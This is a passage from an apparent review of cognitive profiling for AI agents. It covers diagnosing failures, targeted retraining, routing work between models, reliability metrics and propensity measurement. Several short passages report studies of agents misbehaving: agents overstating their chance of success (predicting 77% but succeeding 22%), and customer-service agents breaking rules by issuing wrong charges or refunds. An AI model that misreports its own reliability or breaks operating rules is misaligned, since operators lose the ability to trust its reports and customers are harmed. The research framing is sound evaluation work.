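1. Group the failures by demand. For each demand, compare the agent's pass rates on items where that demand is high and items where it is low, using items that are otherwise alike.
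2. Find the ability whose shortfall best explains the failures, for example with a measurement layout.
3. Test the explanation on new items for which the closest rival explanation predicts a different result.
4. Change the agent, for example by training it on the weak ability, giving it a tool or rewriting its instructions.
5. Measure again with fresh items, and repeat the old control items in case the agent has lost a skill it had before.

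The last step also needs a comparison, because almost any extra training may help. Suppose a developer decides that an agent lacks object permanence, trains it on items with hidden rewards, and sees its pass rate on new items of that kind rise from 10% to 40%. If a copy of the agent trained for equally long on a random mix of items reaches 35%, then choosing the training based on the diagnosis added only five percentage points.

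### Which ability to repair

A developer can use the layout for the Animal-AI competition to predict which repair would help an agent most. If we ignore noise and side bias, the agent's chance of passing is a navigation part multiplied by a vision part, and each part depends on how far the ability exceeds the demand. Suppose an agent with a navigation ability of 3.5 and a visual ability of 0.7 faces a reward at a distance of 2.0 with a size demand of 1.2, and the developer can raise either ability to the top of its scale.

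| | Navigation part | Vision part | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Navigation raised to 5.3 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Vision raised to 1.9 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

Vision is the better repair. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, even perfect navigation could not raise the chance above 0.38.

Which ability is best to improve depends on the item. If the reward is large but far away, with a distance of 5.0 and a size demand of 0.2, the agent passes 11% of the time. Better navigation raises this to 36%, and better vision only to 15%. For an agent that meets both kinds of item equally often, the two repairs give almost the same average pass rate, 36% and 35%. A developer should therefore average over the tasks the agent will face, and over the sampled profiles, since the ability estimates are uncertain.

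Which repair is better also depends on how the abilities combine. If a strength can make up for a weakness, so that the chance of passing depends on the average of the two margins, the agent passes the original item 62% of the time. Raising navigation increases this to 80%, and raising vision increases it to 75%, so navigation becomes the better repair. Because the same profile can support opposite advice under two formulas, it is worth trying a small-scale version of the repair before the full one.

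Even a correct diagnosis won't explain every failure. If we assume that vision and navigation fail independently, vision alone accounts for 74% of the agent's failures on the original item, navigation alone for 10%, and both together for 16%. A navigation error in one failed run is therefore consistent with the profile.

### Diagnosing the Melting Pot entries

Tešić and colleagues used profiles to look for the causes of good and bad results in the Melting Pot contest. Twenty-three teams took part, and each could have up to three final entries. The organisers ran the entries in 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen. In each scenario, copies of the entered agent shared a simulated world with players the organisers had programmed. Most entries played every scenario 80 times.

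The organisers had tagged each scenario with the cooperative demands it made, from a list of 16. Tešić and colleagues removed three tags that duplicated others, and another six because scenarios with those tags did not have lower scores. They reasoned that a demand should make a task harder. But they were choosing the demands after seeing the results, so each of the seven that remained was bound to look like a source of difficulty. A scenario can also make a real demand and still have high scores because everything else about it is easy.

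A developer could use such a profile to find different ways to improve an agent. For example, one of Team 1's entries has an estimated ability of 0.98 to join other players as a visitor, but only 0.42 to reciprocate. Its base chance, which applies whenever a demand is absent, is 0.82. In a scenario that demands only reciprocity, the formula predicts a score of about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer could double that score either by doubling the entry's ability to reciprocate or by raising the base chance by 0.1, which has such a large effect because the base chance enters the formula six times.

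This helps explain why the higher-scoring entries did best where cooperation was not needed. Most tags apply to only a few scenarios, so an entry could hardly reach a high total without a high base chance. The profile can't show whether a high base chance comes from general competence or from a hard-coded policy like the winner's, but it did give a reason to look at how the other leading entries worked.

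The prediction test was fairly easy. Tešić and colleagues averaged the scores over blocks of five runs, which gave 16 results per scenario for most entries, and held back a fifth of these results for testing. Because they split the results rather than the scenarios, the training data usually included other results from the scenario being predicted. XGBoost and tabPFN, a neural network for small tables of data, predicted slightly better than the layout and linear regression.

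The study ends with the diagnosis, and nobody improved an entry's reciprocity and ran it again. It recommends that designers of future contests use more informative tags, avoid duplicates and apply each tag to more scenarios.

### Diagnosing the Concordia entries

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* describes a similar contest for agents built on language models. Twenty-five teams entered agents for simulated situations such as haggling over fruit, organising a strike and negotiating an alliance between villages. All the agents used Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the teams wrote only the code around it. The organisers tagged the situations before the contest began, which is better than tagging them afterwards, but their layout again used only the tags associated with lower scores.

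The best agents differed from the organisers' baseline agent mainly in persuasion, and the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Since every agent used the same model, these differences must come from the teams' code or from chance. An easy experiment, which the study does not include, would be to move a leading agent's persuasion code into the baseline agent and see whether the baseline's results improve.

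An ability such as persuasion may also depend on who the agent has to persuade. The entry that ranked first in the main evaluation came last in the six-agent final, behind the baseline agent. Profiling it against the first set of partners would have given a developer little warning of this drop.

The layouts again predicted less accurately than XGBoost. For some agents, no method predicted better than simply using the average score, so the tags did not explain those agents' failures, at least with this amount of data.

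### Better predictions or better explanations

XGBoost's advantage in both contests is to be expected, because it can learn almost any pattern in the demands, for example that time pressure matters only when the agent also has to reciprocate, while a layout has to follow the formula its designer wrote. Tešić and colleagues call models of this kind *assessors*. An assessor might even learn that an agent succeeds when a demand is low or high but fails in between. Forecasts based on that pattern could be accurate, but no level of a single ability could produce the pattern.

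Debugging an agent requires knowing how a change in its abilities would affect its results. An assessor trained on one agent takes only the item's demands as input, so it can predict what would happen if the reward were closer but not if the agent saw better. A layout can predict the effect of better eyesight if its formula is right.

A developer can use both models. If XGBoost predicts much better than the layout from the same demands, the layout probably leaves out an interaction between demands. If the two do about equally well, the layout loses little accuracy by being simple, and its profile is a reasonable place to start. If neither beats the average, the developer should read the failed runs and look for a new demand before interpreting the profile. Providing an explanation is not enough reason to choose the layout, because a model that predicts badly can still produce a neat list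 of abilities.

### Training a model on its weaknesses

The best evidence that acting on a diagnosis helps comes from training language models. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding a model's weak areas in an existing benchmark. A language model describes the skill that each question requires, and software groups similar descriptions, then divides each group into smaller ones until it reaches single questions. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the problems about combinations and arrangements but 49.1% of those about analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

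The method then searches this tree from the top for groups where the model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a group only if all its larger subgroups are below the threshold too. If a model does badly at algebra overall but well at basic arithmetic, the search continues down the tree until it reaches a group such as abstract algebra.

These are pass rates by category, so a low one may only mean that the questions are hard. That matters less when choosing training material. Zeng and colleagues had a language model write practice problems for Llama 3.1 8B, guided either by the weaknesses EvalTree had found or by a general description of what the benchmark tests. With the same number of problems, those guided by the weaknesses raised accuracy on held-out MATH problems 2.5 times as much as those guided by the description. EvalTree also led to larger gains than two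 other methods of finding weaknesses, and it gave the largest gain for a second model on a programming benchmark.

However, the test problems came from the same benchmark as the diagnosis. A detailed list of weaknesses also shows what kinds of problems the benchmark contains, which could help even if the model weren't especially weak at them. Training another copy on an equally detailed list of the model's strengths would separate this effect from the benefit of targeting its weaknesses.

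*CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used different benchmarks for the diagnosis and the final test. It also sorts the parts of an answer instead of whole questions. A model may fail a mathematics problem because it chose the wrong equation, made an arithmetic error or left out the units, and each fault needs different practice. The researchers started with 1,161 finance and law questions, for which experts had supplied 20,443 marking criteria, such as citing the controlling statute. They grouped the criteria by the skill required and looked for groups that the model often failed.

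They then trained four small models on about 1,000 new examples each, chosen in one of three ways: from the weak criteria, from weak groups of questions as in EvalTree, or at random from the same field. On six separate finance benchmarks, the weak criteria gave the best average for all four models. On seven legal benchmarks, they gave the best average for three models, and the fourth model's result was too close to call. The comparison with random examples shows that the gain did not come just from more practice in finance or law. But the reported margins of error come from running each trained model several times, so they do not show how much the results would change if the researchers repeated the training.

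In *Learn from Weaknesses*, Kim, Kim and Hwang (2026) find the weaknesses of a small agent that operates a computer by giving it and a stronger agent the same tasks. They keep the tasks that only the stronger agent completes, which mostly rules out impossible ones. One language model summarises what the small agent did wrong, and another writes new tasks that target those faults, along with some that explore other parts of the program.

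During training, if the small agent chooses the wrong type of action, such as typing instead of clicking, Kim and colleagues count this as a planning error and correct both the agent's stated intention and the action. If it chooses the right type of action but clicks in the wrong place, they correct only the action. The type of action is a rough test of planning, because two different actions can both be sensible next steps. Average success across eight desktop applications rose from 50.7% to 62.2% for one small agent and from 37.7% to 48.7% for another. Much of that gain may come from copying a stronger agent, but training on the targeted tasks also worked better than training on data produced by other automatic methods on the same budget.

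Other projects diagnose failures differently. *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (2025) lists the skills missing from a model's wrong answers and picks existing practice questions in proportion to how often each skill is missing, or has a stronger model write new ones. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) applies a cognitive diagnosis model to a single language model's answers to its own training questions, so memorised answers could hide a weak skill. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) also looks at combinations of operations, because a model that can count and compare may still fail when a problem requires both at once.

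### Planning, memory or tool use?

Finding the cause is harder when a language-model agent takes dozens of steps, because an early mistake may not cause a failure until much later. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by agents based on GPT-5 and Claude 4 models, on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They varied task length systematically, so length is a controlled demand. A language model then read the failed runs and assigned each failure to one or more of seven categories. These include planning errors and two kinds of memory failure, one where information has dropped out of the text the model can see and one where it is still there but the agent ignores it.

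That distinction is useful because the repairs differ. More storage may help with the first kind of memory failure, while the second may only require repeating an instruction just before the agent needs it. Wang and colleagues report that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. They recommend better planning and memory systems but did not test either repair.

Their labels are also uncertain. Two human experts who labelled the same 40 failed runs had an agreement of 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model reached 0.84, but with only one human annotator. An agent can also succeed less often on longer tasks without having a poor memory. If it gets every step right 98% of the time, however long the task, it will complete 82% of ten-step tasks and 36% of fifty-step tasks.

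An agent may also have an ability but fail to use it in the middle of a task. In the customer-service tasks that *Aegis* (2025) analyses, 75% of GPT-4.1's failures in the airline setting and 88% in the retail setting happened after the agent had found the information it needed. The model could often apply the relevant rule correctly when shown only that rule, but had more trouble when other information surrounded it. A test that isolates the ability would miss this weakness. Shortening what the agent has to read would be a better first fix than training the model on the rules, which it can often apply already.

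Some researchers try to find the exact step that caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark in which a language model reads the record of a failed run by a team of agents and names the agent and step responsible. Models are poor at naming the step. A newer method, AgentRx, has a model write down conditions that a correct run should meet, then checks every step against them. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes this as much easier than judging the raw record.

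Finding the step that caused a failure is hard partly because there may be no single correct answer. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 cases from Who&When and found the official answer uncertain in 14. In most of those, the agents had tried several plans in one run, and each plan had failed for a different reason. GPT-5 named the official step in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

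### Changing one thing and running it again

A more reliable approach is to replace part of the agent's work with a correct version and see whether the failure disappears. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) does this for an assistant that stores facts about its user. The researchers took 722 cases in which the assistant could state a user's preference but didn't act on it. They gave it the conversation in which the user had expressed the preference. If it now succeeded, they concluded that it had failed to retrieve that conversation. If it still failed, they told it the preference outright. If it then succeeded, they concluded that it had misunderstood the conversation, and if it failed again, that it couldn't apply the preference.

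More than half of the errors were failures to understand the conversation, but when users had stated their preference explicitly, retrieval caused nearly half. The method undercounts retrieval failures because it allows only one cause per case. If an assistant would have misunderstood the conversation anyway, the method counts the error as a failure to understand, even if the assistant also failed to find the conversation. The correct versions show a developer which part to improve, but they can't repair an assistant in actual use because nobody is there to supply them.

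Ma and colleagues also treat each diagnosis as a hypothesis. Their system guesses which step went wrong, rewrites the plan or instruction at that point, and reruns the agents from there, leaving the earlier steps unchanged. This turned 18% of failures into successes on one set of tasks, 28% on another, and 49% on simpler mathematical problems with a different team of agents. The reruns confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the hypotheses and left the rest undecided.

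A successful rerun fixes only that run, and the agent may make the same mistake again. The new instruction may also have helped by giving away part of the solution. Since language models don't always respond to the same prompt in the same way, a developer should also rerun some failures unchanged to see how many succeed by chance.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that researchers should not claim an agent failed because of something earlier in its run unless they have tested the claim by running a counterfactual, or used a method that such tests have validated. Someone who labels a failure after reading the record can't tell a cause from something that merely happened in the same run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point to MAST, a well-known classification of failures in teams of agents, whose creators found that failures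 to check the work are also frequent in successful runs. Changes to the design of the agent teams raised their results by 9.4% and 15.6%, but this doesn't establish that the labels on individual failures were right.

They also describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who showed language models the same false claim either as part of the model's own reasoning or as something from a user, a tool or a memory. Models openly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from elsewhere. Someone who saw only the uncorrected errors would probably have misdiagnosed the failure, perhaps concluding that the models couldn't recognise the errors.

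Reruns also have a technical weakness, because the restored situation may differ from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 situations from a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and continued each one with a fixed program in place of a language model. The restored copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 situations when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the position of the random number generator that determined when a tool would fail, and restoring it removed every difference. The final grades matched even before this fix, so a developer who compared only passes and failures would have missed the problem.

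## Using a profile to decide where to deploy an agent

Developers can rarely repair every weakness in an agent, so they or its operator must also decide which work to give it as it is. Knowing when the agent will fail can matter more for this decision than a high average success rate. Suppose system A succeeds 85% of the time on every kind of work. System B averages only 75%, but it succeeds 99% of the time on 70% of the work and 19% of the time on the rest, and its operator can tell in advance which group a task belongs to. An operator who requires 95% reliability can give B 70% of the work but can't give A any.

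| Arrangement | Success rate of the AI systems | Work left for people |
|---|---|---|
| A does everything | 85% | None |
| B does everything | 75% | None |
| B does the work it is good at, A does the rest | 94.8% | None |
| B does the work it is good at, people do the rest | 99% | 30% |

Assume that people never fail and the systems cost almost nothing to run. Giving the remaining 30% to people instead of A then saves money if a person's time on a task costs less than 15% of what a failure costs. When failures are cheap, A is the better single system because its average is higher.

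B loses its advantage if the operator sorts the work badly. Its success rate drops below 95% once more than one in twenty of the tasks it accepts are of the kind it usually fails.

### Refusal rules and operating limits

Unaided, people are poor at predicting which tasks a language model will fail. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people did only slightly better than chance at predicting which questions GPT-4 would get right.

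PredictaBoard scores a language model together with an assessor, which estimates the model's chance of success on each question without seeing its answer. Scoring the assessor alone would not work, because it could perfectly predict the results of a model that always fails. The operator sets a threshold and rejects every question with a lower estimate. The *predictably valid region* is the share of questions the operator can accept while keeping errors within a set tolerance, such as 5%.

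The tolerance applies to the average over all accepted questions, so a system can meet it and still fail dangerously often on some kinds of task. System B could average 95% correct even if 5% of its accepted work were tasks it fails four times out of five. Where a failure could hurt someone, the operator should set a separate limit for each kind of task.

A profile can also help explain why an agent should not be deployed on a task. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task that requires levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its second ability is two levels below what the task requires.

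An ability score is a poor operating limit by itself, because it marks the difficulty level at which the system fails half the time. The model in the earlier worked example had a logical reasoning ability of about 4.2, but its fitted success rate reaches 95% only when task difficulty drops to level 1.7, and 99% only at level 0.3.

Confirming such a limit takes many tests. To show with 95% confidence that a system succeeds at least 95% of the time, an evaluator needs 59 independent passes in a row. For 99% reliability, the number is 299.

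Asking the agent whether it will succeed takes less work than profiling it, but the answer is not safe to rely on alone. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded on only 22% of their tasks. Estimates made before the agent started tended to distinguish successes from failures better than those made in a standard review afterwards, although the difference was not always significant. Estimates were best calibrated when the agent was told to look for bugs in the work.

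Operators can also use a monitor to stop a run that is going badly. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes one method that saved 13% to 26% of an agent's steps, and another that saved 14.6% to 20.4% of the tokens at a false-alarm rate of 5%. But a monitor can score well by detecting only that a task is hard, and an operator with a demand profile could have refused such a task before the run began. To test whether the monitor detects anything more, researchers have to compare successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task.

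### Routing work between models

Rejected work can go to another model instead of a person. Song, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *IRT-Router*, choose the model with the highest value of

score = α × predicted performance − β × cost

where α and β add up to 1 and the most expensive model has a cost of 1. On this scale GPT-4o costs 1 and DeepSeek-Chat 0.028. With α at 0.8, the router picks GPT-4o over DeepSeek-Chat only if its predicted performance is at least 0.24 higher.

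The router's predictions come from a version of item response theory that gives each model several abilities. In tests with 20 models and 12 datasets, the router did better than most of its competitors. It calculates each model's abilities from a short description of the model, including its developer and main features, using a formula fitted to the results of all 20 models. Abilities calculated this way are less direct evidence about a model than a profile of its own results. The routing rule also sets no minimum chance of success, so the router will pick a model even when all of them are likely to fail. An operator who cares about reliability has to add a rule for when to refuse a task.

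Many routers send easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large model. This wastes money on requests that both models would fail. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes a translation router that instead estimates how much the large model would improve on the small one.

The larger model may not be the better one. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) compared two models on a reasoning task in African languages. XLM-R-large was 14.5 percentage points more accurate in Amharic, while mDeBERTa was 22 points more accurate in Igbo. A router that always favored the same model would use the less accurate one in one of these two languages.

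Before choosing a model, some newer routers describe what a request demands, as cognitive profiling does. *SeLMRoute* (2026) uses a fixed set of questions about the request, such as how much it needs to be broken into smaller steps, and then estimates how well each model would do. *VDAR-Router* (2026) uses a written analysis of what makes the request difficult, and assumes that a model performs about equally well on requests that are difficult in the same way. VDAR-Router ranked models effectively on three datasets.

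### The workplace study: from 18 abilities to eight

Employers seldom have a large set of past tasks with recorded demands and results. In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues tried to do without one by profiling six AI systems on existing test questions, asking employees which abilities matter in their work, and combining the profiles with the employees' answers.

Prunty and colleagues began with 18 abilities from psychology, including several kinds of memory, planning, language, theory of mind and object permanence. As in ADeLe, a rubric for each ability describes demands from level 0 to level 5. The questions came from 22 benchmarks, chosen so that rare, demanding questions would be well represented. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash each rated every question on all 18 rubrics, and the researchers averaged the two models' ratings. They then removed 41 questions with invalid ratings, which left 19,535.

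Two abilities were dropped because the raters' rankings of the questions hardly agreed. The correlation was 0.09 for attention and inhibitory control and −0.03 for prospective memory (remembering to carry out a plan). For the other 16 abilities, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.81.

They then merged abilities that tended to occur in the same questions, since a model's results could not separate them. This left eight:

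- Episodic memory, semantic memory (facts), language and object permanence stayed as they were.
- Social cognition combines theory of mind with the perception of emotions.
- Instrumental reasoning combines causal reasoning with recognising what objects, people or information can be useful for.
- Information integration and control combines working memory, cognitive flexibility, metacognition and pattern recognition.
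- Action planning and simulation combines planning, procedural memory, mental simulation and spatial reasoning.

Merging working memory and pattern recognition solved a statistical problem, but it doesn't show that the two abilities are alike. A system that is good at one and poor at the other would get a single middling estimate for both.

### The six profiles

The table shows the estimated abilities. They are on a logarithmic scale, and the estimates for all six systems come from one joint analysis.

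| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | o4-mini | GPT-5-nano | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions passed | 73.3% | 68.4% | 61.8% | 56.0% | 48.7% | 44.8% |
| Semantic memory | 6.25 | 6.12 | 6.34 | 6.17 | 5.73 | 2.95 |
| Social cognition | 4.79 | 4.18 | 4.42 | 2.59 | 4.18 | 4.32 |
| Language | 5.03 | 4.96 | 2.90 | 2.22 | 4.93 | 4.07 |
| Integration and control | 4.90 | 5.06 | 2.92 | 4.19 | 2.21 | 2.91 |
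| Episodic memory | 2.67 | 2.93 | 3.23 | 4.51 | 2.98 | 3.06 |
| Planning and simulation | 4.25 | 2.37 | 1.63 | 1.34 | 0.03 | 2.31 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.05 | −0.51 |
| Object permanence | 0.27 | 0.11 | −0.10 | −0.34 | 0.19 | 1.58 |

Prunty and colleagues conclude that the profiles have remarkably similar shapes, with semantic memory, language and social cognition at the top. This is true on average, but there are large exceptions. For example, GPT-5-nano is weaker in language than in episodic memory, and its profile correlates with Gemini 2.5 Flash's at only about 0.4.

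Part of the similarity may also come from the rating scales. Levels are comparable only within an ability, so a level 3 demand for language may not be as hard as a level 3 demand for object permanence. If the raters gave low object permanence levels to questions that are hard for some other reason, every system would look weak at object permanence.

The strongest systems stand out most in planning and control. Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly leads in planning and simulation, at 4.25 against 2.37 for the runner-up. The two Gemini 3 models also lead in integration and control, but this lead is less certain because GPT-5-nano is only about one standard deviation behind Gemini 3.1 Pro.

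Object permanence has the lowest average, 0.29, and is the lowest ability for four of the six systems, but there are good reasons to doubt that language models are especially bad at it. On average, the estimate had a correlation of 0.73 in the posterior with at least one other ability, so a slightly lower level of either ability could often explain the same failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which passed the fewest questions, has by far the highest estimate for object permanence. The test was also entirely in text, so a low score means that a system did badly on written questions that seemed to involve unseen people or objects, which is very different from losing track of a reward behind a wall.

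The prior for each ability was a bell curve centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 0.8. Several estimates lie more than three standard deviations from that centre, some above and some below. The systems' abilities may be that uneven, or the model may fit their results badly. The study's simulation could not show which explanation is right, because it used the same model to generate and analyse the answers.

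Developers have released newer systems than these six, so the profiles are already out of date as a buying guide.

### What employees said their work requires

The survey drew 539 responses, 125 from people at partner companies and the rest from an online panel. Prunty and colleagues kept the responses of the 410 people who finished, scored at least 50% on a quiz about the abilities, and took at least ten minutes. Each person chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18. For each activity, they gave an imaginary robot helper five abilities and divided 100 points among those abilities.

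Respondents gave the most points to planning, semantic memory, working memory, language and procedural memory for almost every activity. For social activities, they also gave more weight to understanding other people. The company and online groups gave similar answers for most activities, but not for coding, for which only about 20 people supplied weights.

Employees rarely chose object permanence. Prunty and colleagues suggest that this is because people overlook abilities they use automatically. A warehouse worker knows that boxes still exist behind a closed door and has no reason to list this as a skill, but a robot without it would be useless there.

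### The suitability score

To score a system for an activity, Prunty and colleagues take a weighted average of its abilities:

S = (Σ *w* × *θ*^*p*)^(1/*p*)

Here *w* is the ability's share of the points for that activity, and *θ* is *e* raised to the power of the estimate in the table above. Where Prunty and colleagues merged several abilities, each one gets the merged group's estimate. The setting *p* determines how much strengths make up for weaknesses. They use the limit as *p* approaches 0, where the logarithm of S is the weighted average of the estimates.

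Suppose an activity has 40% of its weight on planning, 30% on semantic memory, 20% on language and 10% on object permanence. The logarithm of S would be:

| Rule | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths make up for weaknesses (*p* = 1) | 5.37 | 4.79 |
| Default (*p* approaches 0) | 4.61 | 2.74 |
| Only the weakest ability counts | 0.27 | 0.03 |

GPT-4o-mini looks almost as suitable as Gemini 3.1 Pro under the first rule but far less suitable under the default rule. The survey can't show which rule is right, so the employer has to decide whether good knowledge compensates for poor planning in the particular job.

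In the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first for all 18 activities and Gemini 3 Flash second. When Prunty and colleagues varied *p* between −2 and 2, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost first place only once, for administration at the most compensatory setting. The result is stable because employees gave most activities similar weights. It also means the profiles did little to help choose the best system, since ranking by plain pass rate gives the same top two. The profiles made more difference lower in the ranking, where GPT-4o-mini, for example, did relatively well at building rapport.

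Averaged over the six systems, administration, research and communication ranked as the most suitable activities, and using physical tools and long-term planning as the least. The doubt about the scales also applies to these rankings. An activity scores well if employees gave a lot of weight to semantic memory, and the systems' semantic memory scores may be high partly because that scale's demand levels are set too high.

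The most serious limitation is that the weights measure how important an ability is to a task, not how much of it the task demands. Two accountants might give the same weights to a simple expense report and a complicated tax return, and a system would then get the same score for both. Prunty and colleagues say the score is not a probability of success, and they recommend using it to decide what to try first, then running a pilot. A next step would be to rate samples of real work with the same rubrics as the test questions, so that each task's demands can be compared with the system's abilities.

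### What memory, tools and monitoring change

Prunty and colleagues profiled models on their own, but organisations increasingly use agents with external memory, planning software and tools. These additions can make up for a model's weaknesses, as in the earlier example of a background monitor that supplies object permanence. Similarly, a clear list of available actions can help a model that is bad at recognising what it could do with an object.

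Such additions also create new demands. A model with a monitor has to check it and act on what it finds. If the monitor gives the right location 90% of the time and the model has no other way to find the location, the whole agent can't succeed on more than about 90% of tasks that depend on it, apart from lucky guesses. A profile of the bare model doesn't capture this limit.

The code around a language model can affect performance enough to change which agent is best, as it probably did in the Concordia contest, where the agents differed only in that code. Evaluators should therefore profile the complete agent, with the prompt, tools and permissions it will have when deployed. A second profile of the bare model is also useful, because comparing the two shows which abilities depend on a tool and will disappear if the tool breaks.

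Evaluators need a new profile whenever the model or any of these parts is updated. More training can damage an old skill, as it did for the Animal-AI agents that became worse at basic tasks. A full battery is expensive to repeat, but Zhou and colleagues got consistent profiles from a smaller set of ADeLe questions that left out most items with redundant demands. Evaluators who use Prunty and colleagues' method should analyse the old and new versions together, because overall levels from separate analyses are not comparable.

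### Reliability when the task stays the same

A system can have enough ability for a task and still fail it every few attempts. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models for this, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 general assistant tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, and ran each task five times.

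They measure four aspects of reliability with 12 metrics. *Consistency* is whether the agent gets the same result each time, by similar steps and at similar cost. *Robustness* is whether it still works when instructions are reworded, tools fail or data formats change. *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence matches its results, and *safety* covers how often it breaks rules and how much harm this could do.

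The score for consistent outcomes is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent passes all of them, 0.36 if it passes four, and 0.04 if it passes three. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so the metric makes sense only alongside accuracy.

Most batteries use one attempt per item, so they can't show how consistent an agent is. If an agent passes half the items at some level of demand, it may always pass those items and always fail the others, or it may have an even chance of passing each item. Agents of both kinds get the same ability estimate, and only repeated attempts can distinguish them. The first kind probably has a weakness that evaluators could find by looking for another demand, while every result from the second needs checking.

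Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved much less than accuracy over two years of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures well, but many were sensitive to harmless rewording. Recent models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate on average, but on GAIA they were no better at recognising which tasks they had failed. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. *Switchcraft* (2026) called models 20 times on the same requests and found that results varied more in conversations with several turns.

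The rule-breaking was mostly minor, and the newest models did less of it. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, with one set of surrounding code for each, so their results might not hold for agents in general or with other code. Errors in a test can also distort measurements of reliability. They dropped 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found mistakes in them. Agents looked less predictable on the full set, because an agent that is confident and right seems overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

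One recommendation is to set minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must meet before it moves from a trial into regular use, with stricter levels for agents that act alone. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful if a person checks its work, but it would be a poor choice for issuing refunds unattended.

### From what a system can do to what it tends to do

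Some failures come from a tendency rather than a lack of ability. A customer-service agent may be able to detect that it lacks the information to answer a question, yet answer anyway. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* proposes measuring such tendencies, or *propensities*, alongside abilities. In these measurement models, more ability never lowers the predicted chance of success, but a propensity can be too weak or too strong, so each item has a range of suitable propensity values instead of a single demand.

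One example offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, at $15. A reckless system takes the third and an overcautious one takes the first. If *θ* is the system's risk aversion and the suitable range runs from *l* to *u*, the chance of a good choice is

A × σ(*a* × (*θ* − *l*)) × σ(*a* × (*u* − *θ*))

where *a* sets how steeply the chance falls and A makes it exactly 1 in the middle of the range. For a range from −3 to 1 and the standard settings, the chance is 100% at −1, 90% at 0, 54% at 1 and 17% at 2. Without an upper limit, the formula becomes the ordinary curve for an ability.

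The researchers gave 12 language models instructions that pushed them towards or away from four tendencies: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and answering beyond their knowledge. In most cases the measured tendency closely followed the instructions. A single line in a system prompt can therefore change an agent's profile, which is another reason to test the agent with the prompt it will have when deployed.

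The researchers also tested whether propensities help to predict results on six ordinary benchmarks. Adding ratings of each question's propensity demands to the ratings of its ability demands made no significant difference on familiar benchmarks. On new ones, it raised discrimination by 0.019 on average and helped for 10 of the 12 models. This gain is small, but exam questions are probably a poor test of the effects of risk aversion. They expect propensities to matter more for agents that work for a long time or deal with others.

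*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the list to 28, including conscientiousness, competitiveness and need for power. One language model wrote 8,376 multiple-choice items and another rated them. Both ends of the rated range were within one level of the intended range for 83% of the items, but matched it exactly for only 31%. The researchers have not yet used the battery to profile any AI system. It is also unknown whether an agent's answers to multiple-choice items predict what it does when it manages real money or a real database.

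### Profiles in safety decisions

An evaluator could use a profile to interpret a dangerous-capability test. A system might score high on questions about cyberattacks through knowledge alone, but carrying out an attack also takes planning. The profile would help show which of these abilities the system has. Measuring its tendency to break rules would add information that ability scores don't contain.

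Using cognitive profiles to decide where to deploy agents is so far mostly a proposal. Zhou and colleagues expect policy-makers and regulators to adapt their scales, and Romero and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for AI suggests considering propensities. Neither paper describes a regulator approving or refusing a system because of its cognitive profile. To do so, a regulator would need to set a pass mark and show that systems above it cause less harm, and neither study tested this.

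### Questions to answer before relying on a profile

1. Did the evaluators test the complete agent, with its current model, prompt, memory, tools and permissions?
2. Does the battery include the kinds of task the agent will do, at the levels of demand it will meet, and in the same form? Text questions are weak evidence about work with cameras or physical objects.
3. Does the profile predict results on a sample of the organisation's own tasks, and does it do so better than the average score or a simple list of known weak spots?
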